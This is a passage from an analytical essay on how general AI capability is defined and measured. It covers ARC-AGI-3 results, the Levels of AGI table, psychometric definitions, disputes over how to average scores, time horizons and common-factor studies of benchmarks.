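Chollet's practical answer was a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), meant to require only basic knowledge that people are born with. If every puzzle is new and nobody needs special knowledge, differences in preparation should matter less. The third generation, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of short games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to win.

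ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that people can solve all the games. It tried the games on about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. Buntz (2026) recalls in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that every leading AI system scored below 1 percent when the test came out, with the best at 0.50 percent.

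Astra, the OpenAI model released in September 2026, was tested with two set-ups. In the standard one, which is the same for every company's models, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The other uses OpenAI's software to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to compress long histories. The table gives ARC Prize's results at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

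| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | OpenAI's set-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the score as 99.9 percent. Both figures are correct, but the 62.7 percent is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because they all take the test under the same conditions. To judge what Astra can do, the 99.9 percent is more useful, since anyone who wanted to use its full ability would choose the better set-up. That set-up was also cheaper, at about $19,000 for the whole test against $26,000 for the best standard run.

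Astra also learned the games quickly. With OpenAI's set-up at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure. Counting actions is a way of measuring experience within the game, so the result is close to what Chollet wanted to know, but it leaves out the vast amount of material that Astra learned from beforehand. People are still extremely energy-efficient. ARC Prize estimates that a player's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game.

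ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It does not claim that Astra has reached this. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world. When the foundation launched the test, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, which is consistent with a definition that covers "any skill". Still, the result makes it hard to argue that current AI can only repeat what it has memorised.

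### Present ability and future ability

Safety researchers can give Chollet their usual reply, that danger depends on what a system can do, however it acquired the ability. Chollet accepts that skill at a task is the right thing to measure when only the task matters. Only the task matters to a laboratory deciding whether its model can help someone make a weapon.

But this reply covers only what the system can do at the time of the test. Suppose two models fail a test of laboratory skills with the same score, but one would need 10,000 worked examples to pass and the other only five attempts with feedback. After release, a persistent user could teach the second model the skill in an afternoon. Removing dangerous material from its training data would also give less protection, since it could learn the material from a document that a user supplied.

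Learning is something a system can do, so a capability definition can include it. Testers could report what a model can do now and how much it improves with a fixed amount of practice. They would not need Chollet's full formula, because it doesn't matter for predicting danger whether a model learns quickly thanks to a good design or to years of earlier training.

### Generality depends on the tasks

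*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that nobody can say whether a system is AGI without specifying a range of tasks and how much each one counts. Majumdar's definition also requires a way of scoring performance and a budget for resources such as computing power and time. A system is AGI relative to these choices if it meets nine conditions, which include breadth, quick adaptation and accurately estimating its chance of success.

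The central proof applies to any system that does well at one task and badly at another. Such a system can meet the definition if the first task gets all the weight, but fails if the second does. This is a more extreme version of the toy case. If the three environments in that case had equal weights, the generalist would win by 0.6 to 0.33, a much bigger margin than with either language. Legg and Hutter had tried to avoid choosing tasks by including every computable environment, but the choice of language still gave some environments more weight than others.

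If Legg and Hutter's formula weighted all environments equally, it could not rank one learning method above another. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, all methods do equally well when their results are averaged equally over every possible problem. Critics used this theorem against the formula, and Legg and Hutter correctly replied that it doesn't apply because they give simple environments more weight. They thereby concede that a general system is general only for some kinds of world. This concession is small in practice, since everyone who might use or fear the system lives in the same world.

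Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the tasks can stop a system from being AGI, but the proof shows something weaker. If the definition lets a system fail at 5 percent of tasks, moving slightly more than 5 percent of the weight to a task the system cannot do disqualifies it. A modest change in the test could therefore make a borderline system lose its AGI status, which would matter a great deal if a contract depended on it.

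Majumdar also concludes that no program could correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. A laboratory could still gather good evidence about one particular system, just as programmers test software even though no program can find every fault in all software.

Majumdar concludes that forecasts of when AGI will arrive are "category errors" if they do not specify the tasks. This is a good objection to forecasts that give only a date, but some do specify tasks. The AI Futures Project, for example, ties its TED-AI milestone to 95 percent of remote jobs in the US. Majumdar's own definition would be a poor choice for safety work, because one of its nine conditions is that the system rarely breaks constraints, including safety rules. An extremely capable system that often broke these constraints would not count as AGI.

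A hospital and a bank have good reasons to choose different tasks, and each can state its choice exactly. Catastrophic risk poses a harder problem for these formulas, because they all rely on averages or on success at most tasks. A system that could do only one task out of 100 would average 0.01, even if that task was starting a pandemic.

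## How are general capabilities scored in real systems?

Nobody can calculate an exact score for general ability, so researchers measure real systems with rougher methods. They rank a system against people, give it tests adapted from human psychology, or work out how long a task it can complete. Each method requires choosing tasks and a comparison group, and these choices can greatly change the result.

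### Levels of AGI

In "Levels of AGI", Morris and colleagues replace the single threshold for general AI with a table. The rows are levels of performance, and the columns separate narrow systems from general ones. The table's examples date from 2023.

| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Online services where people do the work, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
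| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
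| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

A general system's level is the standard it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. Morris and colleagues rated the language models of 2023 "Emerging AGI" because these models performed close to the level of an unskilled person on most tasks.

Rival definitions of AGI correspond to different levels in the table, so two people who disagree about whether a chatbot is AGI may still agree about its level. When Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, they were describing the table's Emerging AGI. Legg's definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, fits Competent AGI best, and the definition in OpenAI's Charter is closer to Virtuoso AGI.

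Morris and colleagues based the table on six principles for defining AGI. The first is to focus on capabilities, not processes. The other five are:

- A definition should cover both generality and performance.
- It should require cognitive tasks but not physical ones, since robots lag behind other AI. The cognitive tasks should include metacognitive ones, which involve managing one's own thinking, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.
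- It should refer to a system's potential, not its deployment.
- Tests should resemble real tasks that people value, even if those are harder to mark than a quiz.
- It should describe a path with several stages, like the levels of driving automation, so that people can link particular risks to each stage.

The principle of rating a system's potential can conflict with the principle of testing it realistically. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it made better pictures than most people can draw. But most users did not know how to word requests well, so in practice it might have been only Competent. They conclude that tests should approximate actual use. That is reasonable for predicting economic effects, but safety testers need the higher rating because one skilled user may be enough to cause harm.

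Morris and colleagues expect job losses to become a serious risk at the Expert level, and threats to humanity's survival to emerge mostly at the Virtuoso and Superhuman levels. At lower levels, they think harm is more likely to come from how people use AI. They also warn that the order in which a system gains its skills matters, because one that mastered chemical engineering before ethical reasoning could be dangerous. A laboratory would not learn this from the system's level, which reflects only how well the system does on most tasks. They therefore lean towards including dangerous abilities in tests for AGI, though they accept that a public test could help malicious people improve those abilities.

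The main weakness of "Levels of AGI" is that it proposes no test. It rates a system by its performance on "most" tasks, but doesn't specify which tasks count, whether any are compulsory or how many a system must pass. Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be very high but below 100 percent, since people's abilities are also uneven and people still count as generally intelligent. Suppose a system outperforms 90 percent of skilled adults on 70 out of 100 tasks and does no better than an unskilled person on the other 30. It would be Expert AGI if "most" means more than half, but only Emerging AGI if "most" means at least 90 percent.

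In its textbook, CeSIA adopts the table and estimates that GPT-4 outperforms about half of skilled adults on perhaps 15 to 20 percent of cognitive tasks. Nobody can check such a figure without an agreed list of tasks.

### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

The writer Benjamin Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that a 2025 update of "Levels of AGI" still rated AI as Emerging. In March 2026, a Google DeepMind team that included Morris and Legg proposed a way to test AI systems. Their paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these.

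Testers would give the system a wide range of tasks it has not seen before, and an independent body would check the tasks and the results. A large sample of people would then do the same tasks under the same conditions. For each faculty, the testers would calculate what percentage of those people the system outperforms.

The result is a profile of ten percentiles, one for each faculty, instead of a single level. A system above the median in all ten would match at least half the sample in each. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would still want further tests, because no sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability.

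"Levels of AGI" compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill, whereas the newer framework uses a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Most adults have never written a computer program, so a system could program better than the median person in the new sample but much worse than the median programmer. Scoring above the new sample's median therefore does not necessarily make a system Competent as "Levels of AGI" defines it.

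Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often do not disclose how the parts work and users never interact with the model on its own. This makes some tests harder to interpret. If a system can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz measures how well the system searches rather than what it remembers. Burnell and colleagues recommend deciding for each test which tools to allow, and giving the human participants the same ones.

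The framework is supposed to cover what a system can do, not how it does it, but it doesn't always keep to this. Its description of reasoning normally excludes "automatic pattern matching". It also lists generating internal thoughts as an ability, with the caveat that this may be impossible to evaluate. If two systems reach equally good conclusions on every new problem, a tester has no grounds for saying that only one of them can reason.

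Burnell and colleagues give profiles only for three imaginary systems. They say that much of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition lacks good tests, and that many existing tests are public, so a model may have trained on the answers. Google announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), along with a contest to build tests for it on Kaggle, a data science competition site.

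### Ten tests from human psychology

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) had already scored two real models in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who warns about AI risk, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models.

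The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Over more than a century, researchers gave people many kinds of mental tests and used a statistical method called factor analysis to find which results tend to rise and fall together. The resulting theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow this theory.

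Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities into ten domains worth 10 percentage points each. The table gives a typical task for each domain and the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain | Typical task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the force on an object moving at constant speed | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
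| Mathematics | Solve a problem in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that fits several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after it has rotated | 0 | 4 |
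| Auditory processing | Decide whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly find the largest number in a list | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Within each domain, individual abilities have their own weights. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction (finding the rule behind a pattern) is worth 4 points. Deduction and working out what other people believe are worth 2 each, and planning and adapting to feedback are worth 1 each. GPT-5 lost 2 points on induction and 1 on adaptation.

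Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. They stopped learning when their training ended, so they began each session with no memory of earlier ones. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, considered this the only gap that needed a breakthrough and expected ordinary engineering to close the others. Adam Khoja, who also co-wrote the definition, gave a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030.

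People mark the tests by hand, using descriptions of the tasks and whatever good test questions exist at the time, so a company cannot raise its score just by training on a fixed set of answers. However, two markers may disagree about the same model. A full score requires mastery of every domain, so many people with university degrees would fall short of 100 percent.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition for its precise comparison group and its use of well-established tests, but finds it ambiguous about whether a system must act without being asked. A model that can plan a trip on request might never detect that a trip needs planning. This difference matters when deciding whether to leave a system in charge of an office.

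### A human theory for a capability definition

Hendrycks and colleagues based their capability definition on a theory of human intelligence because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, and because psychologists have spent decades designing tests that each isolate one ability. This is an odd basis, since a capability definition is supposed to leave open whether a machine works like a person.

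Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure abilities separately because an AI system's strength in one area can mask a weakness in another, which they call a "capability contortion". A model that cannot store new memories can reread a long record of earlier work every time it starts, and a model that often misremembers facts can look them up. They argue that these workarounds are inefficient and fail on tasks that involve weeks of accumulated information.

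That is a good reason to mark a system down if the workarounds do fail. But if an AI used notes to remember a client's wishes for a year as reliably as a good assistant, it would have to get full credit under a capability definition, since people rely on notebooks too. A memory test with a long enough delay could show whether the workarounds fail, without anyone deciding whether the machine has "real" memory.

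Another difficulty is that a test designed for people may measure something else in a machine. Morris and colleagues warned in "Levels of AGI" that traditional tests of human intelligence might not be valid for computers. For example, Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known test in which people complete visual patterns, when they received the puzzles as text instead of images. With text, the models did better than most people. The usual version had therefore partly measured how well the models could see. This is rarely a problem when testing people, because most of them see the patterns easily.

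Many of the ten domains also have little to do with catastrophe. A system that scored zero for vision, hearing and speed could get at most 70 percent, but it might still design a pathogen. Hendrycks and colleagues define such dangers separately from their AGI score. "Pandemic AI" can create new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI" can carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. They also define "Recursive AI", which can do all AI research without people. They say some of these could arrive before AGI, so a government that waited for a score of 100 percent might prepare too late.

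### Scores for newer models

The 57 percent score is for a model from August 2025, so it shouldn't be quoted as the state of AI today. A year later, the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In a guess that nobody had tested, Todd expected the later GPT-5.4 to score higher, especially on memory if it had suitable software around it, but doubted that it would reach 100 percent in every domain.

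Some of the old scores are probably out of date. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, the ability to work out unstated rules from feedback, but Astra has since scored almost perfectly on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which require much the same skill.

Memory may have improved less. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, reports that Astra invents its own notation for unfamiliar games but discards it afterwards instead of building on it in later tasks. A person would probably keep a useful notation.

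### The dispute over averaging

Suppose a system scores 90 percent in nine domains and zero in long-term memory storage. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, of its scores is 81 percent. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, so the single zero brings it to 0 percent.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system can then earn 9 points for speed even if it cannot retain what it learns. He doubts that such a system should be called generally intelligent.

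Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, develops this objection into an alternative score. Abilities depend on one another, he argues, because lasting learning needs memory and reasoning needs somewhere to hold the parts of a problem. The weakest ability can therefore limit the whole system, and a strong one elsewhere cannot make up for it. Fourati uses a family of averages that includes both means:

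score = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores, and p controls how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. When p is 1, the result is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean. When p is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which penalises weaknesses even more. Fourati's own measure is the average result over all values of p from −1 to 1.

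| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's measure | 7% | 24% |

The 58 percent comes from an earlier version of GPT-5's scores. GPT-5 scored zero in one domain, so its geometric mean should be zero rather than 16 percent, but Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth of the full score. In the example with nine scores of 90 percent, that raises the geometric mean from 0 to about 23 percent. With a billionth instead of a millionth, it would be about 11 percent. Fourati suggests treating the replacement value as the smallest detectable competence, but it is assumed rather than measured, and it has a large effect on the result.

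The geometric mean also exaggerates some improvements. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from zero to 30 percent and nothing else changed, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57 to 60 percent, while its true geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 54 percent. Fourati welcomes such large gains as a sign that fixing the worst weakness matters most. That may be right for a job that depends on memory, but GPT-5 could already write programs and solve hard mathematics problems, so a score of zero described it poorly.

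The result also depends on how finely someone divides the abilities. GPT-5 got full marks for recognising speech and most of the marks for its voice, but none for rhythm or musical judgement. When Fourati applies the geometric mean within the auditory domain, the score falls from 60 percent to almost zero, even though the system transcribes speech well. A deaf professor might score zero for auditory processing, and the geometric mean would then put their general intelligence at zero.

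Fourati supports his measure by noting that the 24 percent it gives GPT-5 is close to the roughly 18 percent that a version of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of reasoning puzzles. This is weak evidence because the two percentages measure different things, and how closely they match depends on how hard the puzzles are.

The two sides score systems differently, but both recognize the limits of a single number. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a system with a total of 90 percent and no memory storage would be badly impaired, and they recommend publishing all ten scores. Fourati accepts that no single number can capture general intelligence. With the full profile, a tester can look at the abilities that a particular danger requires. Breaking into a power grid, for example, takes planning and working memory but not a sense of rhythm.

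### Measuring by time

None of these scores shows how long a system can keep working on a problem. An AI might beat an expert who has ten minutes but lose badly to one who has a week. In 2023 Richard Ngo proposed a definition that includes time, in which a system is a "t-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who are given time t. A one-second AGI has to recognise objects in pictures, a one-hour AGI do well in exams, and a one-month AGI carry out large projects. Ngo extended the idea to groups of people and suggested that a superintelligence would beat all eight billion humans working together for a year.

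METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a similar idea to measure real systems. It records how long skilled people take to complete each task, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the human time increases. The model's "time horizon" is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent, though the model itself may finish much sooner. In March 2025 METR put the best model's horizon at about an hour and found that the longest horizon among models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

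Huxiu reports that GPT-6 completes 12-hour tasks with 50 percent reliability but reaches 80 percent only on 70-minute tasks. If the success rate follows the S-shaped curve that METR normally uses, GPT-6 would reach 90 percent only on tasks of about 18 minutes.

The right figure depends on the decision. A company that wants AI to run its payroll needs near certainty, so a 12-hour horizon at 50 percent success is of little use to it. An attacker can often tell at once whether a break-in has worked, and try again if it hasn't. With five independent attempts at 50 percent each, the chance of at least one success is about 97 percent, although the failures might alert the defenders.

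A 12-hour horizon would not make a system a 12-hour AGI in Ngo's sense, because METR mostly uses software tasks with a clear measure of success, while Ngo's definition covers most cognitive tasks. In 2026 Todd described models that could finish coding tasks lasting several hours but were worse than almost anyone at a job spread over several days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom.

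Longer tasks would also help settle the argument about memory. If notes and long records are a poor substitute for learning, a system that relies on them should start to fail on work that takes people several weeks. Such tests are expensive because METR's method requires someone to spend those weeks doing each task first.

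## Do the capabilities rise together?

Most capability definitions apply one label to many abilities. That works best if planning, research, persuasion and deception arrive at about the same time. Krakovna expects them to, because all of them probably improve with scale. If they do, a government could watch the abilities that are easy to test and treat progress in them as a warning about the others. If the abilities arrive separately, no single threshold separates general AI from other AI, and a system could become very good at deceiving people while still failing most tests of generality.

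Developers compare models using standard sets of tasks called benchmarks, and models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. But this may be only because some models are bigger and newer than others, and few benchmarks cover the abilities that worry safety researchers most.

### What a common factor is

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted a theory of human intelligence based on factor analysis, a method that starts from a table of test scores. If 100 pupils take tests in reading, history and algebra, and those who do well in one subject usually do well in the others, most of the table can be reproduced from a single number for each pupil, called a common factor. If history scores rise with reading scores but not with algebra scores, each pupil needs two numbers. Several of the studies below use a similar method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the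 scores that captures as much of the difference between test-takers as possible.

Researchers report what share of the variance, meaning the differences in scores, the first factor or component explains. The share depends on how strongly the tests correlate, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step. If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, and there are K tests, then for principal components:

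share explained = (1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

With five unrelated tests, the first component still explains 20 percent of the variance. It explains 60 percent if every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, and 92 percent if every pair correlates at 0.9. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that people's scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.5 on average, and that a general factor typically explains 40 to 50 percent of the variance.

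### One factor or three?

Ilić and Gignac found a stronger pattern in language models. They took scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a public repository, and narrowed the set to 591 distinct models. Scores on the 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning all correlated positively with one another, with an average correlation of 0.73. One general factor explained 66 percent of the variance.

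However, the tests were fairly similar. Two were high-school history exams, whose scores correlated at 0.97, and none tested spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac accept that this may have inflated the factor, so they call it "artificial general ability" instead of AGI. They also discuss a proposal to define AGI as the correlation among test scores. Under that definition, a group of weak models could show general intelligence, just as people do at every level of ability, so it would be useless as a sign of danger.

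*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors in the performance of 29 models on 27 tasks: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (the ability to predict text). Reasoning correlated with comprehension at 0.51, but with language modelling at only 0.22, which is too weak to distinguish from zero in a sample this small. The statistical fit was poor, though a second method better suited to small samples gave the same three factors.

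The choice of tests probably explains part of the disagreement. Burnell and colleagues included several direct measures of text prediction, while Ilić and Gignac included none. *ADELE technical blog* cites the conflict as a sign that the tests were not varied enough. Psychologists took decades to assemble a suitable set of tests for people, and AI may need a different one.

Later work mostly supports one dominant factor. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) extracted a general measure of capability to check whether safety benchmarks measure anything else. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) examined the factor itself.

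| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ren and colleagues, before chat training | 27 | 12 | 78% |
| Ren and colleagues, after chat training | 26 | 12 | 71% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

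The highest figure comes from the fewest models and tests. In a more varied set of tests that included video, computer use and games, the first component explained only about half the variance, according to *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

Ren and colleagues found that some safety benchmarks largely measure general capability. Scores on MT-Bench, which rates how well a model's replies match human preferences, had a 0.79 correlation with general capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model and present its better score as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". But *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports that more capable models tended to do worse on AgentHarm, a test of whether AI agents go along with harmful requests, though this pattern disappeared when Meta's models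 were excluded. It found too little in common among such safety tests to infer a general safety factor.

### Why the scores rise together

Among children aged 5 to 15, better spellers are also better at the long jump, because older children are better at both. The link largely disappears among ten-year-olds. Release date and computing power could create a similar link between the capabilities of AI models.

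Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but cautions that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. METR's time-horizon results, for example, cover models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that factor models "mistake LLM scale for a capability", and that treating scale separately explains the scores better.

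Krakauer checked the effect of time by subtracting from each score the score expected for the model's release date. The first component still explained 77 percent of the variance, down from 90. So models that score higher than expected for their release date on one test tend to do so on the others too. Scale could still be the cause, because two models released in the same month can differ greatly in size and training.

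Differences in size alone don't seem to explain why some models score higher than others on the general factor. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and a model's number of parameters, the values it learns in training. A straight-line relation with size can therefore explain about 29 percent (0.54 squared) of the differences between models on that factor. But developers can train a small model for longer, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to the computing power used to train a model.

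Whether the factor is an ability or just scale may not matter to a forecaster as long as developers keep scaling, but it does matter when they change how they train models. In Burnell and colleagues' sample, for example, models trained to follow instructions were better at reasoning but worse at predicting text.

Krakauer argues that the common factor is already weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 percent of the variance in scores among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 percent among those released from September 2024 onward. Models that reason at length before answering first appeared that September. The second figure is based on four models. Recent models also score close to the maximum on some of these tests, so there are few differences to correlate.

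Krakauer also reports that after removing the common factor from five benchmarks, most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. This is mostly a result of arithmetic, so it is little evidence that models trade one ability for another. The factor is close to a plain average of the five scores, so what remains must add up to about zero, and five remainders that add up to zero and have equal variance have an average correlation of exactly −0.25. The exceptions are more informative, with competition mathematics still positively correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with writing short programs.

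Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one.

Epoch AI finds some evidence for the contingent world in a weak second component, which it calls "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are good at working as agents but poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the benefits apparently did not spread to everything else. Epoch AI considers the heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence. In a contingent world, a developer could more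 easily leave out an ability such as deception, but a malicious developer could also build that ability without the others.

### Epoch AI's index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, turned the common factor into a scale that can compare models even if they never took the same test. They had only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Their method gives each model one capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a:

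expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases beyond that point. A computer then searches for the capability, difficulty and slope values that best reproduce the known scores.

On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the predictions explained an average of 81 percent of the variation. Ho and colleagues accept that one number cannot really describe a model's capabilities. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming test and worse on one involving images, while Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern.

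The public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, now combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low even if it is very capable in its own field, and it publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity index uses many tests that the general one leaves out, so a laboratory that watched only the general index could overlook a model built for hacking.

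### Astra's uneven results

OpenAI's Astra scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, but 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which tests how well AI can automate work. These are OpenAI's own figures, collected in AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Astra also scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is done through typed commands.

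Astra's profile is probably uneven by human standards, since most people would score zero on FrontierMath Tier 4. But percentages from different tests aren't enough to establish this, because 41 percent could be better or worse than a competent office worker's score. Giving the same people both tests would show how uneven Astra is. Epoch AI also suspects that people pay more attention to benchmarks on which the best models do badly, so some low scores will be in the news however capable the models become.

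A system's capabilities can share a common factor and still be uneven. Suppose one number determines everything a system can do, and Ho and colleagues' formula holds perfectly with a slope of 1. Suppose also that mathematics has a difficulty of 1 and office projects have a difficulty of 4.

| Capability | Mathematics | Office projects | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 45 |
| 3 | 88% | 27% | 61 |
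| 5 | 98% | 73% | 25 |

Both scores rise at every step, but the gap between them widens before it narrows. If skilled people score 90 percent on both tests, the system matches them in mathematics at a capability of about 3.2 and in office projects at about 6.2. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models have been gaining about 0.55 units a year. At that pace, the system would match skilled people in office projects more than five years after it matched them in mathematics, even though a single factor explains every score.

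### The "growing chasm"

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable if its result is easy to check, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. Open-ended tasks include choosing a research question and judging whether the answer is worth publishing.

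Their evidence includes an experiment in which AI agents tried to do open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the resulting papers. One round of reviews can show that a gap exists but not that it is growing, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with better models. Such a gap could plausibly persist because developers can reward a model automatically, millions of times, for answers that a computer can check, while judging open-ended work is slower and less reliable.

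Most benchmarks rely on answers that are easy to mark, so the factor studies provide little evidence about abilities that are hard to mark. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, argue that current benchmarks largely fail to measure several functions of the human brain, including monitoring one's own thinking, lifelong learning and social reasoning. These functions are hard to infer from behaviour alone, which would also make them hard to learn from records of what people wrote or did. The factor studies hardly cover persuasion and deception either, so Krakovna's expectation remains largely untested for the abilities that matter most to her argument.

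If the chasm is real, it could delay PASTA, because people would still have to choose the problems and judge the results. It would offer much less protection against hacking, because a successful break-in is easy to verify. Some persuasion may be too, since a company can automatically record whether a customer bought something.

### One threshold or a list?

A definition that requires human-level performance on virtually all tasks is met only when the last capability reaches that level. If the last one is managing a long, vague project, a system could be superhuman at breaking into networks for years before it counts as general AI.

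Separate thresholds for hacking, pathogen design or automated research avoid this problem, as does a profile like the one Hendrycks and colleagues publish. These approaches take more work, because each capability needs its own tests, and whoever writes the list may leave something out. The common factor helps with both difficulties, because a jump in a model's general score is a reason to expect gains elsewhere, including in abilities that nobody thought to list.

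The general score cannot replace separate tests for dangerous skills. Even on well-covered benchmarks, Ho and colleagues' method left about a fifth of the variation unexplained, and a developer may deliberately train a model to be better at one dangerous skill than its general score would suggest. A laboratory could test every new model for hacking and pathogen design, and run extra tests when the general score rises.

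## How much do forecasts and laws depend on the wording?

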